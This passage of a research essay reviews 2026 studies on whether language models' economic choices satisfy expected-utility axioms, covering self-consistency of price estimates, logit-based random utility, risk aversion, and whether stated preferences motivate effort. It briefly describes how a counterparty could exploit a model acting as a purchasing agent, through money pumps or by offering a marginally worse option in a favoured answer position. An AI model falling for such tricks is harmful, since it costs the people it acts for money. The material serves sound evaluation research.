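In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026), a model reads a description of a person's tastes and estimates how much money things are worth to that person. It either names the most the person would pay for an item, or compares two priced offers and says how much the second price would have to change to make the person indifferent between them.

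A model's estimates of what two options are worth should agree with its answer when asked directly how much cheaper one would have to be to match the other. Suppose a model estimates that someone would pay up to $300 for one hotel room and $250 for another, and that the rooms cost $200 and $180. The first is worth $100 more than its price to that person and the second $70 more, so the second would have to be $30 cheaper to match the first. If the model's direct answer is $50, no single set of dollar values fits all its answers.

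Ford and colleagues asked each of six models 300 questions about flights, apartments and hotels, divided into nine groups, and repeated each question 15 times. For Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.5, GPT-OSS 120B and Llama 3.3 70B, no set of dollar values fitted the average answers in any group. For Qwen 3.6 27B, the test ruled out a fit in only four groups. Qwen was not necessarily the most consistent, because its answers about hotels were further from the best-fitting values than any other model's. These answers may have varied too much for the test to rule out a fit.

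The typical error was 1.6% to 6.1% of the price for flights and apartments, and 18.9% to 44.9% for hotels. The two ways of asking clearly favoured opposite offers in 2.1% to 12.5% of comparisons, depending on the model. A purchasing agent built on such a model could therefore buy a different flight if its designer phrased the question differently.

This is weaker evidence against expected-utility maximisation than it may seem. The test assumes that a dollar is always worth the same to the buyer, which may not hold for someone on a tight budget, even if they satisfy all four axioms. The values also belong to the person in the description, so the inconsistency may lie in the model's picture of that person. For the second premise, though, the source of the inconsistency matters less than whether it costs the customer money, and Ford and colleagues didn't test whether a seller could exploit it.

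### Preferences read from probabilities

Buchanan and Foster (2026) write in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* that if a model's choices form a cycle, a counterparty could use a money pump to extract wealth from the person the model acts for. They tested for cycles but didn't offer the models any trades.

Their method relies on how a language model produces text. At each step, the model gives every possible next word or symbol a score, called a logit, and turns the scores into probabilities. At the usual setting, the odds of answering "A" rather than "B" are *e* raised to the difference between the two logits. If A's logit is higher by 1, A is about 2.7 times as likely as B, or 73% against 27%. Buchanan and Foster show that this rule is mathematically the same as a random-utility model. They can read the scores directly from an open-weight model, but for most of the proprietary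 models' choices they had to infer them from repeated samples.

They offered investment portfolios to twelve models that answer without reasoning first, including GPT-4o, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. Each portfolio had an expected return and a standard deviation, which measures its risk. Every model preferred portfolios with higher returns and lower risk. When a model preferred one portfolio to a second and the second to a third, it nearly always preferred the first to the third. Scores on this test ranged from 0.857 for Claude 4.5 Haiku to a perfect 1 for four models.

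The models did much worse on two other tests. When both portfolios were identical, several models nearly always picked the same letter. Adding a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others often changed the relative odds of choosing those two. On a scale where 1 means no change, Gemma 4 31B averaged 0.122. In a single comparison, that score would mean the odds had changed by a factor of about 15. This second test concerns the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which is different from the independence axiom about lotteries. The "completeness" test also differs from the completeness axiom, since it measures only how reliably a model answers with one of the letters on offer.

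A model loses nothing by picking the same letter when the portfolios are identical, as Buchanan and Foster say, but it could lose money if one is very slightly worse. A trader might offer the model its own portfolio minus a cent, in the favoured position. The transitivity scores don't measure vulnerability to this trick, because the researchers first averaged the results over both orders.

Every model was averse to risk, but some were more averse than others. Buchanan and Foster summarise each model's attitude with the formula

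*V* = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

where μ is the expected return, σ the standard deviation and β the aversion to risk. Take a portfolio that returns 10% with a standard deviation of 30, and another that returns 14% with a standard deviation of 40. Qwen 3 14B, with β = 0.003, values them at 7.0 and 8.6 and chooses the second. Ministral 3 8B, with β = 0.011, values them at −1.0 and −5.8 and chooses the first. Both models ranked portfolios almost without cycles, so knowing that they are consistent wouldn't tell a customer which portfolio they will buy. The third premise needs the value of β as well. Developers may be able to choose it, since Buchanan and Foster retrained Llama 3.1 8B to match two different targets closely.

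### Testing all four axioms

In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested whether models from several families satisfy the axioms of completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Across families and sizes, models that reasoned before answering satisfied the axioms more often than models that didn't. Tak and colleagues conclude that models often fail basic requirements of rationality when they answer without reasoning. Together with the results on ladders, this suggests that consistency depends on how a developer runs a model as well as on how it was trained.

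Some of the questions let a model answer "Indifferent" as well as "A" or "B". This separates indifference from preference, but a model with a preferential gap still has no suitable answer. The written reasoning also casts doubt on whether the answers always express preferences. When offered $20 or $30, Qwen3-8B reasoned that it couldn't receive money and should therefore answer "Indifferent", but then answered "B", the $30.

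With reasoning on, the smaller Qwen3-4B chose between sure sums and gambles almost exactly by expected winnings. But it strongly preferred a 50% chance of winning to an unknown chance. This preference alone violates no axiom, because the model's estimate of the unknown chance may have been below 50%. To show a violation, researchers would have to offer bets both for and against the same uncertain event, as in Ellsberg's urn.

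The model's attitude to risk also changed with its instructions. When the prompt told it to act as though it were afraid, it almost never gambled, however good the odds. But prompts of this kind lowered its compliance with the axioms only modestly. A forecaster who had measured the model's utilities in one setting could therefore be badly wrong about its choices in another, even if the model was fairly consistent in both.

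### Preferences that don't motivate

The most direct test of the third premise is whether a model works harder for an outcome it says it prefers. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, began by fitting utilities for seven models: DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus. Some outcomes were policies, and others were numbers of lives saved among people of a given religion or nationality, or among animals of a given species. The fitted utilities predicted held-out choices with an average accuracy of 0.944 and a minimum of 0.889 across the 28 fits.

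The models then translated from Chinese and wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical failures. Each prompt described the task as a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. In each pair of prompts, one offered an outcome from the top third of that model's ranking and the other an outcome from the bottom third. Three other language models judged which piece of writing was better, without being shown the outcomes offered.

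The work done for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which was within the margin of error of 50%. None of the seven models showed a reliable improvement on any of the four tasks.

Zhou and Ackerman checked whether the models could do better work and whether the judges could recognise it. When they added a plea to take the competition seriously, the resulting work won 76.8% of the time. Calling the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" gave 61.2%. Preferred outcomes didn't improve the writing even when the alternative was no outcome at all, which counts against the explanation that a model would try hard in either case because saving lives is good even at the bottom of the ranking.

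Harmful consequences did make a difference. When winning would fund something that developers had probably trained the models to oppose, their work beat work done with no sponsor only 40.5% of the time. So a model can respond to what its success would bring about, but the outcome's position on a fitted utility scale doesn't predict how. The models may also have doubted that the sponsor existed, although the sponsor behind the harmful offers was equally imaginary.

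The results are compatible with those of Mazeika and colleagues, because even their open questions asked a model to name a choice. Zhou and Ackerman also cite an earlier study by Slama and colleagues, in which models' preferences predicted the advice they gave about donations and which requests they refused. But those preferences had mixed effects or none on how well the models did a task. A utility function fitted to forced choices may therefore predict what a model will recommend much better than it predicts which outcomes the model will work for.

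### Scatter in a model's mistakes

*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) uses "incoherence" differently, to mean how much a model's errors vary between attempts. Suppose the right answer to a problem is 10. One model always answers 14, and another answers 6 half the time and 14 the other half. Both have an average squared error of 16. The first model's error is all bias, because it makes the same mistake every time, while the second's is all variance, because its answers average 10. The study found that variance makes up a larger share of the error as models reason for longer, and that the effect of scale depended on the task.

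This doesn't conflict with the finding that reasoning usually makes choices more consistent, because scattered errors don't violate any preference axiom. A fruit buyer who accepts the same three trades every morning has cyclic preferences but no scatter, and a model with an orderly ranking of outcomes may still make widely scattered errors in difficult arithmetic. The scatter matters for the third premise. If a system's mistakes became more erratic the longer it worked, we could predict less of its behaviour even if we knew its preferences exactly.
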